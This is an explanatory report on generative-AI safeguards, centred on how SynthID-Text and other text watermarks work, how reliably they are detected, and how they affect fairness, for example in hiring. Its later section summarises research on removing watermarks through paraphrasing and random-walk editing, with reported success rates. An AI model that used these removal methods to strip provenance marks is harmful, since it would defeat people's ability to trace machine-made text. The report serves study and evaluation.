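# Watermarks, explainability records, fairness-aware algorithms and bias audits for generative AI: how each works, how reliable it is, and where they conflict

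## The four safeguards and the question each one answers

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Two worries about these systems recur in law and policy: people often cannot tell machine-made content from human work, and the systems may treat or depict some groups worse than others. Lawmakers and companies commonly respond with four technical safeguards, each suited to answering a different question.

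- Did this system make it? A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. A program called a detector can find the pattern if it holds the right key.
- Why did it come out this way? An explainability record is stored material that should let someone reconstruct or explain an output, such as logs, documentation of the model or the model's written reasoning.
- Can developers reduce the difference between groups? A fairness-aware algorithm is a change to data, training, internal activations, prompts or outputs that aims to do so.
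- How large is the difference? A bias audit is a test that measures whether a system treats or depicts groups differently.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A hiring tool can have a perfect watermark and still discriminate, and a careful audit can find a large gap between groups without identifying its cause.

### How the models produce text and pictures

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of the next token as p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where x₍<ₜ₎ is the text before position t. Anthropic's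 *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather. The next word is very unlikely to be "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and a random number determines which one appears.

Entropy measures how much choice the model has at each step. The usual formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate token and the sum covers all of them. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the model will almost always pick the first. Anthropic gives the example of the word after "Principia" in the title of Newton's book, where only "Mathematica" is right. The operator's settings also affect entropy. A low "temperature" concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and other settings exclude unlikely ones. Dathathri and colleagues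 add that larger models tend to be more certain, and that training on human feedback can lower entropy further.

Many text watermarks work by influencing these free choices. In SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method behind the marks in Gemini and newer Claude models, a secret key influences the draw, and a detector with the same key can later check for its traces. The key has no effect where the model has no choice. Watermarks can still affect facts, because factual tokens do not always have low entropy. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) reports the entropy of factual tokens for four types of fact, and many lay above the cut-off below which one watermark, SWEET, leaves the text alone. When a model's probability is spread over several dates or names, the watermark can influence which one it writes.

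The same draw can produce differences between groups. Suppose that, in a story about a nurse, a model gives "her" a probability of 90% and "his" 10%. No single story is wrong, but over thousands of stories about 90% of the nurses will be women. A developer can shift those probabilities through training or instructions, and an auditor can estimate them by running the model many times.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to real pictures and trains a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's written prompt. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 as examples. Other image models work more like language models, building a picture in sequence, with each piece depending on the pieces before it (Shirvani, *Image Generation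 Models*, 2026). OpenAI (2025) places GPT-4o's image generator in this group. With either design, a developer can add a watermark during generation or to the finished pixels, and can change who appears in the pictures by rebalancing the training data or rewording the prompt.

### One hiring tool, four safeguards

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a job. A language model summarises and scores each one, and a recruiter reads only the summaries of the highest-scoring ones.

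If the model's provider watermarks its text, as EU rules have begun to require, someone with the key could test in a later dispute whether a summary on file probably came from that model. Anthropic says such a test gives only a likelihood, works poorly on short passages, and cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The score is a single number, which is too short to test. The watermark also doesn't show whether the summary is accurate. *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, likewise notes that authenticated content may still be false.

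Two other techniques do a similar job to a watermark. Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are cryptographically signed metadata attached to a file that state how it was made. The signature exposes tampering, but NTIA notes that anyone can reproduce the content without the metadata. With fingerprinting, the provider stores a compact identifier computed from each output and checks later copies against it. Dathathri and colleagues object to keeping a record of all generated text because it requires scale and coordination and raises privacy concerns. Those concerns would be acute for summaries of people's careers.

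An explainability record for the same tool would hold the résumé, the prompt, the model version, the settings, the summary, the score and perhaps a written reason. A rejected applicant could at least learn what went in and what came out, but explaining how the model got from one to the other is harder. In *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) contrast simple models, whose rules people can read directly, with complex models that need an explanation built afterwards. Such an explanation may rank the inputs by importance, or it may be counterfactual, such as "with $10,000 more income, the applicant would have got the loan." These explanations are approximations, so they may not be faithful, meaning they may not report what actually caused the output. For example, the hiring model may write "limited management experience" about an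 applicant whose name lowered the score. One applicant's record also doesn't show how the other 1,999 fared.

A fairness-aware algorithm would change the ranking. Oesterling and colleagues sort the methods by whether they apply before training (for instance, balancing the data), during training (adding a fairness term to the objective) or afterwards (correcting the results). An employer that rents a finished model can usually change only the prompt, the inputs and the results. Deleting applicants' names is an easy first step.

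Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) simulated hiring in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*. They had GPT-4o write 250 fictional résumés for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, identical except for a stereotypically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name and a matching email address. Small language models summarised the résumés, and another language model played the hiring manager. With summaries from Llama-2-7B, white candidates got interviews at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. The researchers then had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and showed the manager the names separately. The bias fell significantly, so most of it had probably come from the summaries. The researchers do not claim that the simulation closely matches real hiring, but it shows how text that contains no decision can still lead to a gap in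 interview rates.

Deleting names doesn't settle which difference should disappear. Oesterling and colleagues imagine a company filling four managerial posts from an applicant pool split evenly among four age groups, where half of the qualified applicants belong to one group. Demographic parity, which means equal selection rates, requires one hire from each group. Equality of opportunity, which means equal selection rates among the qualified, requires two hires from the group with half the qualified applicants, so no set of four hires satisfies both. Counterfactual fairness requires that the recommendation stay the same if only the applicant's age changes. Someone has to choose one of these definitions before an algorithm can be designed to meet it.

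A bias audit of the tool would start from selection rates, the share of each group that the tool passes. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio. If the tool passes 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, relies on ratios of this kind. The ratio does not show why the gap exists or whether the tool ranks candidates well. A tool that gives everyone the same score would have an excellent ratio. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms used to screen résumés and found that several that looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

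### Ordinary use and deliberate failure

Each safeguard needs two assessments of its reliability, one in ordinary use and one when someone wants it to fail. For watermarks, the results can differ widely. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) reports that the SynthID-Text detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, found the mark in every unaltered text from the model Mistral-7B, but in only 23% to 35% of texts after automatic paraphrasing. Changing marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark is called removal. An attacker can also attempt forgery, which means putting the mark on content that the watermarked system did not produce.

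The operator of a safeguard may want it to fail. A vendor that must publish a bias audit, for example, benefits when the audit reports little bias. Zollo and colleagues use "d-hacking" to mean settling, deliberately or not, on a discrimination test whose reassuring result does not hold up in practice. In one experiment, they used seven other models to write hostile questions and compared how often four chatbots responded with toxic remarks about women. Llama3-8B looked worst across the whole panel of tests but best on questions from Mistral-7B alone, which an auditor could have chosen in good faith.

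Fairness-aware algorithms have a similar weakness. Oesterling and colleagues warn that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and prompting do not guarantee that a generative model is free of bias, and that users can easily undo the correction.

### False positives and base rates

A detector gives a false positive when it reports unmarked content as marked, and a false negative when it misses marked content. It computes a score and compares it with a threshold, so a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Dathathri and colleagues report their results at a false-positive rate of 1%, while ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* treats 0.1% as realistic.

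A detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate wrongly flags 1,000 of every million human texts. How likely a flag is to be right depends on the base rate, the share of scanned texts that carry the mark. Suppose the detector finds 90% of marked texts. If it scans a million human texts and a million marked ones, it flags 900,000 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so 99.9% of its flags are right. If it scans a million human texts and only 1,000 marked ones, it flags 900 correctly and the same 1,000 wrongly, so fewer than half of its flags are right. An employer that scanned cover letters and rejected every flagged applicant would need to know the base rate among those letters.

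Developers can check a false-positive rate directly if they have enough unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on another text watermark, reports such a check on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. A version of the detector that gives more weight to high-entropy tokens kept to its stated error rates. Developers can also let a detector abstain when the score is unclear, as Dathathri and colleagues did. This kept errors low but left some texts undecided.

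A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because another company's model may use a different key or no watermark. Employers might instead use commercial "AI detectors", which analyze writing style without a key. Dathathri and colleagues caution that these tools may produce more false positives for some groups, such as non-native speakers. Using them in hiring could therefore lead to unequal treatment.

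### Why generative models are harder to test than classifiers

Most methods for measuring and reducing bias were developed for classifiers, which sort each case into one of a few fixed categories, such as "interview" and "reject". Auditing a classifier is simple in principle because the auditor can count the decisions for each group and compare the rates. A generative model's output is open-ended, so the auditor must first decide what to count.

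The résumé simulation shows how badly that choice can go wrong. Zollo and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference text's wording a summary reproduces. Each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 across the four groups, and Llama-2-7B had the best average. A developer relying on ROUGE would therefore have picked Llama-2-7B, which had a 5% interview gap, over Gemma-2-2B, whose gap was below 2%. Measures closer to the task, such as the tone and length of the summaries and whether they mentioned signs of reliability, favoured Gemma-2-2B.

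Outputs also vary from run to run because the model draws tokens at random. The same résumé may score 7 on one run and 6 on the next, so an auditor who runs each résumé only once cannot tell a difference between groups from noise. Settings that users control can also change the results. Zollo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of women from four ethnic groups while raising the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At a value of 3, an automatic classifier rated the four groups about equally sexualised. From 7 upwards, it rated the pictures of Latina women far higher than the rest, a difference that an audit run only at 3 would have missed.

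General language models are also used in ways that nobody planned for. The same model may write code, draft letters and rank job applicants, whereas a bank's loan classifier only judges loan applications. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer chain, in which data and computing suppliers, model providers and app developers each control a different part of the system. The provider cannot test every prompt that its customers will write. In the hiring example, the employer wrote the instruction describing a strong candidate to the model, so an audit that the provider ran before release could not have included it.

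## The text watermark in Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude mark their text with the same method, SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* announced it in May 2024, and *Nature* published the technical details that October. Anthropic adopted a version of it in August 2026. The method replaces the random numbers that pick each token with numbers that depend on a secret key, without adding hidden characters or extra words.

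### Aaronson's proposal and the green list

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this kind of watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI. As he explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the server would pick tokens using a pseudorandom function, g, which gives every short run of consecutive tokens a number that looks random to anyone without the key. When the model rates several tokens as equally likely, the server picks the one that produces the highest g. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can add up g across the text and find an unusually high total.

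*MirrorMark* (2026) describes the detector for the general case, where tokens have different probabilities. For each token, the detector recomputes a number u between 0 and 1. These numbers are spread evenly in unmarked text and tend to be closer to 1 in marked text. The detector adds up −log(1 − u) over all the tokens, which gives more weight to values close to 1. A u of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total, while a u of 0.99 adds 4.6. Unmarked text averages 1 per token.

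OpenAI built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. He saw two drawbacks in storing everything GPT writes instead: users would lose privacy, and a database cannot separate text that only GPT would have written from text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method. Before each token, the software uses the key and the preceding token to pick a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list", then raises the scores of the green tokens and samples as usual. The detector counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, about half the tokens in an unmarked text will be green, and a marked text will have more.

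This method changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model describing the weather gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%, and the bonus multiplies a green token's odds by about 7.4 (a bonus of 2 on the logarithmic scale that models use). If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises from 10% to 45%. If only "grey" is green, the probability of "overcast" falls to 1.5%. The average of the two cases is about 23%, so the model writes its second choice more than twice as often as it would without the watermark. A smaller bonus distorts the text less but is harder to detect.

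### How the tournament picks a token

SynthID-Text keeps Aaronson's principle and changes how the key settles the choice. Dathathri and colleagues call their procedure Tournament sampling. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. The software feeds the last four tokens and the secret key into a hash function, which scrambles them into a single number, the seed. The same four tokens and the same key always produce the same seed.
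2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a series of g-values, one for each round of the tournament. In the usual setting a g-value is either 0 or 1, with equal chances.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, and the same token can appear several times among them.
4. The software pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value for the first round goes through, and a coin flip settles ties. The four winners meet in a second round under new g-values, and then the last two meet in a third. The final winner becomes the next token in the text.

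A likely word still usually wins because it fills most of the places in the draw, while a word the model would almost never choose rarely enters it. Anthropic gives the example of "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast" that the watermark will not make Claude use.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Played out literally, such a tournament would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token. Software can skip the draws and calculate each token's chance of winning. With two candidates per match and g-values of 0 or 1, one round turns a token's probability p(x) into

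p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G),

where G is the total probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1. Repeating the calculation for each round gives the final probabilities, and the software draws one token from them. Google has released the code, and developers can use it through Transformers, a widely used software library from the company Hugging Face.

### Two candidates per match, or more

The formula also shows why the watermark need not change how often words appear on average. In the weather example, if "grey" has a g-value of 1 and "overcast" has 0, then G is 0.9 and the probability of "grey" rises to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. With the g-values reversed, G is 0.1 and the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These average 0.9, the model's original probability. In general, g(x) and G both average one half over random seeds, so they cancel and leave p(x). Dathathri and colleagues call this property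 single-token non-distortion. Their proof covers any number of rounds, because each round uses fresh g-values. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) relies on the same theorems for its own watermark.

With three candidates per match, the average no longer matches the model's original 90% probability for "grey". "Grey" wins 99.9% of the time when the g-values favour it and 72.9% when they favour "overcast", for an average of 86.4%. This distortionary setting leaves a stronger mark, because the best of three g-values is more often a 1 than the best of two, but it selects less likely words more often than the model otherwise would. Google chose the non-distortionary setting for Gemini.

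That guarantee is an average over seeds, but under a given key, the same four tokens always produce the same seed. If a phrase recurs within an answer, the watermark favours the same next word each time, which can make the text loop. The software therefore skips the watermark whenever the last four tokens have already served as a context in the same answer. Separate answers can still share contexts, so several answers to the same question tend to resemble each other more than they would without the watermark, a loss of diversity that Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. The software could store contexts across many answers, but that takes more computing and can make the watermark harder to detect.

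### What the detector calculates

The detector needs the text, the key and the program that splits text into tokens, but not the language model. For each token, it recomputes the seed from the previous four tokens and looks up the g-values, which it then averages across the text. In unwatermarked text, the average should be close to 0.5, because the writer chose the words without regard to the g-values.

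In a tournament with one round and two candidates, for example, the winner's expected g-value depends on whether the candidates are the same token. If they are, the g-value is 1 half the time, so the expected value is 0.5. If they differ, the winner's g-value is 0 only when both candidates have a g-value of 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected value is 0.75. If the model always had two equally likely tokens to choose from, the candidates would differ at half the steps, and the expected mean would be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

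How surprising is a mean of 0.625? That depends on the length of the text. The mean of T fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 0.5/√T. The z-score measures how many of these standard deviations separate the observed mean from 0.5:

z = (mean − 0.5) / (0.5/√T).

At 200 tokens the standard deviation is about 0.035 and z is about 3.5. At 50 tokens the standard deviation doubles and z falls to 1.8. Keeping false positives to 1% requires a z above 2.33, so a detector with that threshold would typically catch the 200-token passage and miss the 50-token one.

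Code often allows less choice than prose. If the candidates differ at only a tenth of the steps, the expected mean is 0.525, and the z-score at 200 tokens is about 0.7.

| Text | Tokens | Steps where the candidates differ | Expected mean | Expected z | Chance of detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 200 | 1 in 2 | 0.625 | 3.5 | about 89% |
| Prose | 50 | 1 in 2 | 0.625 | 1.8 | about 28% |
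| Rigid code | 200 | 1 in 10 | 0.525 | 0.7 | about 5% |
| Rigid code | 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.525 | 3.5 | about 89% |

The signal in the code is one-fifth as strong as in the prose, so the code needs 5², or 25, times as many tokens to reach the same z-score.

Real tournaments have more rounds. Each round adds evidence, but less than the one before, because the remaining candidates are less varied. With two equally likely tokens, the candidates differ in 50% of first-round matches and in about 44% of second-round matches. The last rounds contribute mostly noise, yet a plain average gives them the same weight as the first. In *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) proved that extra rounds can therefore weaken the plain average, and they designed an attack that exploits this. They also proved that the "Bayesian" detector from the *Nature* paper is more robust.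 It learns from examples how marked and unmarked text score in each round, then estimates which of the two better explains a new text.

### False alarms with a single key

The z-score rests on the assumption that the g-values of unmarked text behave like independent coin flips. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether real text meets this assumption. They drew 1,000 random keys for each of several watermarks, ran the detectors on up to 10,000 unmarked passages from each of a dozen text collections, and counted the false alarms.

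Their main complaint is that many published guarantees average over all possible keys, while a provider picks one key and uses it for everything. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a provider that picked one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of human texts. This can happen because the same phrases recur across human writing, so a key that gives high values to common phrases raises the scores of many human texts at once. SynthID-Text has less of this problem than the green-list method, since a run of four tokens recurs less often than a single token. On the worst text collection, 5.1% of keys for the plain-average detector had a false-positive rate above 1.5%, compared with 14.7% of keys for the green list.

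The Bayesian detector did much worse. No formula gives its false-positive rate, so its operator has to set the threshold by running it on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues used ordinary web pages, and the detector met its 1% target on other pages from the same collection. On Python code, it missed the target with all 1,000 keys and flagged more than a third of the unmarked programs on average, so a programmer who had never used an AI model could easily be accused of using one.

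Google and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they run the Bayesian detector. Dao and colleagues suspect that a version of it is in use, because the *Nature* paper concentrates on it, but they could not confirm this. *TextSeal* leaves the Bayesian detector out of its comparison and warns that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

A stricter threshold can limit false positives for the detector that uses the plain average. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% for almost any key, Dao and colleagues flag a text only if the standard calculation gives unmarked text a 0.0025% chance or less of scoring as high. With that threshold, no key's false-positive rate exceeded 1.5% on any collection. The detection rate on marked passages of 1,000 tokens fell from 97.8% to 93.4%, and short passages generally lose more. This method doesn't work for the Bayesian detector, which lacks the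 formula the method depends on.

### The trial on Gemini's users

Before Google watermarked all of Gemini's text, it tested whether users would notice. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to the ordinary version, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, and both differences were well within the range of chance.

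The researchers supported this with a smaller test on Gemma 7B, an open Google model. Human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. They had no significant preference for either on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers noticeably worse on average, but it is weaker evidence about rare errors. Only some users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and few of those will have checked a date or a dosage first, so this kind of test could miss a small rise in factual mistakes.

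The watermark slows the model very little. Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds per token without it and 15.615 with a tournament of 30 rounds, an increase of 0.57%. Large services often speed up their models with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues describe two ways to combine this with the watermark, one that preserves the strength of the mark but may slow the system down, and another that preserves the speed but may weaken the mark.

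They measured detection separately, on open models from Google and the French company Mistral. At equal length and a 1% false-positive rate, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling, which descends from Aaronson's proposal. Its lead was widest at low temperatures, where the model has less choice. In texts of 200 tokens, the distortionary version also had much higher detection rates than the green-list method for the same loss of quality. The live trial compared only ratings, so it does not show how often Google's detector finds the mark in everyday Gemini answers, which include plenty of short replies and code.

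### Claude's watermark since August 2026

Anthropic announced its text watermark on August 14, 2026, twelve days after the EU's marking rules took effect. New Claude models have to support it from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from the new Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. The mark applies in the chat app, in the programming tool Claude Code, in the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model), and when customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Although the law behind it is European, Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark by region.

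Text from six of the older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p from its default. (Top-k limits sampling to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability.) The six are Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't explain why they differ. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text itself works at any temperature above zero, any top-p and any top-k of at least 2, so the cause probably lies in how Anthropic fitted the mark to these models.

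Few people can check for the mark. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to applications from regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output can also use it. A university could apply, but a student it accuses is not on the list. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time. Files are easier to check because anyone can use the company's free tool to read the Content Credentials that Claude attaches to them.

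Anthropic acknowledges that a detected mark does not show how much of the text Claude wrote, and that it cannot identify the user, the organisation or the conversation. Someone may also have changed the text afterwards or combined it with other material.

A negative result proves even less, because the text may have come from a Claude model that had no watermark at the time, or someone may have edited, paraphrased or translated it since.

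### Human writing that carries a mark

Many people write their own text and ask a model to correct or translate it. Critics of watermarking object that this could leave a watermark in the writer's own work, and that a teacher or employer would take it as proof of cheating.

Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. When Claude proofreads a text, it copies nearly all the words from the original, so only its corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected.

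The one-round example supports this for light editing. Suppose Claude corrects 20 tokens in a 400-token letter. Even if the two candidates differed at all 20 steps, the expected mean would rise only from 0.5 to 0.5125, and z would be 0.5. No sensible threshold would flag the letter. If Claude rewrote half the letter and the candidates differed at half of the rewritten steps, z would reach 2.5, and a detector set to 1% false positives would probably flag it. The score rises gradually between these two cases, so there is no natural cutoff between proofreading and ghostwriting. A real detector with 30 rounds would pick up smaller changes than this example suggests.

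Anthropic concedes that a translation by Claude carries a full watermark even if a person wrote every sentence of the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. If one job applicant writes a careful cover letter in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, while another sends whatever Claude produces from a one-line request, both letters carry the mark and the detector cannot tell them apart. People who work in a second language have the most reason to use a model this way, so most of the harm would fall on them if employers treated a mark as evidence of dishonesty.

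The technology can't fix this, because the mark correctly shows that Claude chose the words. The outcome depends on what readers conclude from the mark. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a 2026 commentary from Monash University in Australia, welcomes the marks but argues that they need to be accompanied by a shared social understanding.

### OpenAI's long delay, and the other providers

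OpenAI, where Aaronson developed the idea, took about four years to release a text watermark. According to an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, a working method had by then been ready for about a year. The company's own market research suggests one reason for holding it back. In an April 2023 survey quoted by Willison (2024), nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it marked its text and a rival did not. In the same survey, 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. Willison, a software developer, concluded that with several good chatbots on the market, a watermark would put its maker at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats.

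A law that binds all the major providers removes much of that disadvantage. On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain, presenting it as a response to the EU's AI Act. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from OpenAI, still describes text watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company has been more cautious than Anthropic about where it applies text watermarks. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex were to start marking eligible users' text in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can switch the mark on for selected models, but it is off by default.

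Like SynthID-Text, textGrain uses a key and the four preceding tokens to influence the draw of the next token. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but has published no figures for that comparison. OpenAI reports that, with a target of 1% false positives, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", as expected for text with less freedom in its wording. OpenAI gives the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives.

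Other companies should follow, since around 190 signatories have joined the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Open models are harder to watermark because SynthID-Text and textGrain both work in the sampling step, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can replace that step with an ordinary random draw. Some researchers put the mark into the model's weights instead. GaussMark, for example, adds a small amount of key-dependent noise to part of the network, which users cannot easily switch off. No detector covers every provider. A school checking an essay for marks from both Claude and ChatGPT would have to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and neither test would flag an essay from an unmarked open model.

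## Removing and forging text watermarks

Anyone can weaken a text watermark by changing the words that carry it. Researchers disagree about whether a determined editor can always remove the mark without spoiling the text, and about how much work that takes. Their results are hard to compare because they tested different edits. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of robustness has to state what happened to the text between generation and detection. A test on untouched text gives only an upper limit on what a detector will find in practice.

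### The argument that no strong watermark is possible

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that "strong" watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without making the output much worse. The theorem does not rule out "weak" watermarks, which only have to withstand a specified set of changes, such as edits to a few words.

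One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text answers the request as well as the original did. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because checking a text is usually no harder than writing it. The other assumption is that the attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into any other.

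The attacker makes a small change to the text, keeps the new version if it is at least as good as the original, and repeats. In this process, known as a random walk, the text eventually stops depending on what the watermarked model wrote, much as the order of a pack of cards stops depending on its starting order after enough shuffles. Since the attacker chose the changes without knowing the key, the final text has no connection to the key.

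Suppose a million different essays would earn the same grade, and the detector flags 1% of them, or 10,000. The watermarked model produces one of those 10,000. If the walk ends at a random essay among the million, the detector has a 1% chance of flagging it, the same as for an essay by someone who never used the model. A stronger watermark would not help, because to catch more of the attacker's essays, the detector would have to flag more good essays in general, including human ones.

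The simplest version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false-positive rate. The rate is halved because this version assumes only that the walk works from answers of at least median quality. A fuller version assumes that the walk also works from weaker answers, which brings the success rate close to 1 − ε.

The theorem covers attacks that preserve a text's quality but not necessarily its meaning. A student who wants a good grade can accept an essay that argues something else, but someone who needs to preserve the meaning of a particular contract can make far fewer changes. If a question has only one correct answer, the walk has no other acceptable answer to move to, but the model also has no free choices in which to place a watermark.

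The theorem also gives little indication of how much computation the attack needs. The number of attempted changes grows in proportion to t/p, where t is the mixing time (the number of steps before the text loses its connection to the starting point) and p is the chance that one change preserves quality. If half of all changes preserve quality, the attacker needs about two attempts per step. But the theorem doesn't give a value for t, which could be a few hundred for some texts and impractically large for others.

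Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on news texts of about 200 tokens from the model Llama-2-7B. The average z-score of the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just under the cut-off for 5% false positives, and the averages for two other text watermarks also fell below that cut-off. GPT-4 judged the originals only slightly better than the altered texts. Because these scores are averages, a detector with that cut-off would still have caught some of the altered texts, but one with a higher cut-off would have caught fewer.

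### Testing the two assumptions

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. The study used three watermarks on text from Llama-3.1-70B: a green list and two methods designed to resist paraphrasing. It did not test SynthID-Text.

To test the mixing assumption, researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result came from. If the walk had gone on long enough, the models could only have guessed. But they identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, although the researchers had to pass a few hard cases to stronger models. The walks had therefore stopped well short of the point that the theorem requires. The watermarks may still have been removed, since an edited story can keep its plot while losing most of its original wording.

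To test the quality assumption, the researchers compared human verdicts on 795 altered texts with the verdicts of automatic judges. The best judge, GPT-4o with extra training, had an F1 score of 77%, a measure that balances two kinds of error. The paper's summary mislabels this figure as accuracy. Over hundreds of steps, a judge's mistakes accumulate, so an attacker ends up with damaged text or gets stuck after rejecting good changes.

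The researchers then ran the whole attack, and it removed the watermark 26% of the time. Volunteers compared a sample of the successful results with the originals and judged about 60% of them worse. The success rate was about 10% when counting only texts that kept their quality. This run tested both assumptions together, with a limited number of steps and a judge that had scored only 70%. The researchers used that judge because GPT-4o cost too much to run at every step.

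The two figures show that this attack was slow and unreliable with the models of the time. One kind of full-document rewriting took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours. These results don't refute the theorem, which assumes a perfect judge and as many steps as the attacker needs.

Success rates also varied widely by attack method and watermark. Rewriting one sentence at a time defeated the SIR watermark in 75% of cases, or 49% after human review, while changing single words never defeated the Adaptive watermark. An attacker would pick whatever works best, so the average across methods understates the risk. If the attackers had been able to watch the detector's score and stop at its lowest point, they would have succeeded 36% of the time instead of 26%, before any human review. Better judges would probably raise all of these rates, as Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge,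 and language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o.

Both papers assume that the attacker's models are weaker than the watermarked one. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model could have it write the text from scratch. Even with a weaker model, few people would make hundreds of small changes when they could ask for a single paraphrase.

### What survives each kind of edit

*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten watermarks against the same set of edits. The table shows the share of marked texts that the detectors still caught, using results updated in 2025. In those tests, Qwen2.5-14B wrote conclusions for academic papers, and each detector was set to 1% false positives. The "fixed green list" is Unigram, a watermark that favours the same tokens throughout instead of choosing a new list at every step.

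| Edit | SynthID-Text | Green list | Fixed green list | Aaronson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
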